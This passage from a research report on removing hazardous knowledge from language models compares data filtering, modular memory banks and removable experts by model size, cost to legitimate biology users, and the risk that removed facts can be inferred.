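| 160 million | 18 million | 4.6 billion | 34.1% | 35.7% | 40.3% |
| 410 million | 50 million | 12.7 billion | 40.9% | 41.8% | 45.9% |
| 1.4 billion | 153 million | 21.1 billion | 49.7% | 51.3% | 54.9% |

Topic blocks did much better than the single block, so the gain comes mainly from loading relevant knowledge. The two were nearly equal on questions about common knowledge. Topic blocks helped most with rare facts, raising the largest model's accuracy on the atomic numbers of the least-mentioned elements from 17% to 83%. Using the blocks takes about 10% more computing per answer, and training the smallest model with its bank took less than 1.7 times as much computing as training the anchor alone. The main drawback is the storage required, which ranges from 9 to 42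 gigabytes.

In a preliminary test of removal, Pouransari and colleagues blocked the one-sixteenth of the bank that best matched questions about atomic numbers. Accuracy fell from 70% to 20% in the model with 410 million weights. They didn't measure what else the model lost, or whether fine-tuning the anchor could restore the knowledge. An automatic measure of similarity defines the topics, so their boundaries may not separate safe knowledge from dangerous knowledge. Even the narrowest topics in use average about 780,000 documents each, so deleting a block is much coarser than forgetting a single training episode.

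### Model sizes

These experiments mostly use models much smaller than those people rely on.

| Method | Largest model tested |
|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 254 million weights |
| Limited memory language models | 382 million |
| Suppression during pretraining | 1 billion |
| Hierarchical memories | 1.4 billion, plus a bank of 21.1 billion |
| Subject modules | 5 billion |
| Data filtering | 6.9 billion |
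| Removable experts | 35 billion |

Removable experts are the only method that was tested on capable, recently released models, and the only one that works on models that are already trained. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are closest in size to Llama 3's 8B model, which Meta trained on about 27 times as many tokens. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model could answer half of the standard hazardous biology questions, whereas the original Qwen3.5 model answered 83%.

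The trends in these experiments are encouraging. Roland and colleagues found that filtered and modular models fell further behind ordinary ones on the removed subjects as model size grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Shilov and colleagues found that, in models of 8 to 64 million weights, less unlabelled text leaked into the general weights of the larger models. But larger models also learn more from each example, so a filter that misses the same share of hazardous documents may leave them with more hazardous knowledge. Nobody has published a test that shows which effect is larger at the scale of the leading models. Several major developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, have mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but as of 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

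### Ordinary science and legitimate uses

Removing a hazardous subject also removes some of the knowledge that doctors and biology students need, and this loss is easy to miss in a score averaged over many subjects. After Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology from their three models, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57–75% of the fall in general-knowledge scores, but made up only 15% of the test questions. In the Wikipedia experiment, even the weak filter made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

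Giving different people different versions of a model would reduce how much useful knowledge legitimate users lose. A company could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else, or give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive papers. Someone would have to decide who qualifies, and a stolen copy of the full model would contain everything. Developers who release a model's weights publicly cannot make such exceptions.

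As with the date of the Tormouth bridge, a model might infer hazardous information from facts that nobody would want to remove. A model that reasons better can infer more from the same facts, so how much a developer would have to filter depends on the model. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible by any method when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with useful ones.

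The experiments provide little evidence about how well models can infer removed knowledge from the facts they retain. They mostly measure how well a model predicts text on the removed subject or answers multiple-choice questions about it, and small models are poor at long chains of reasoning anyway. A better test would take a capable model trained on filtered data and let it reason at length about questions whose answers are absent from that data but follow from several facts in it. Researchers could use a harmless subject and compare the model's answers with those of an unfiltered model and of a filtered model that also lacks the underlying facts.
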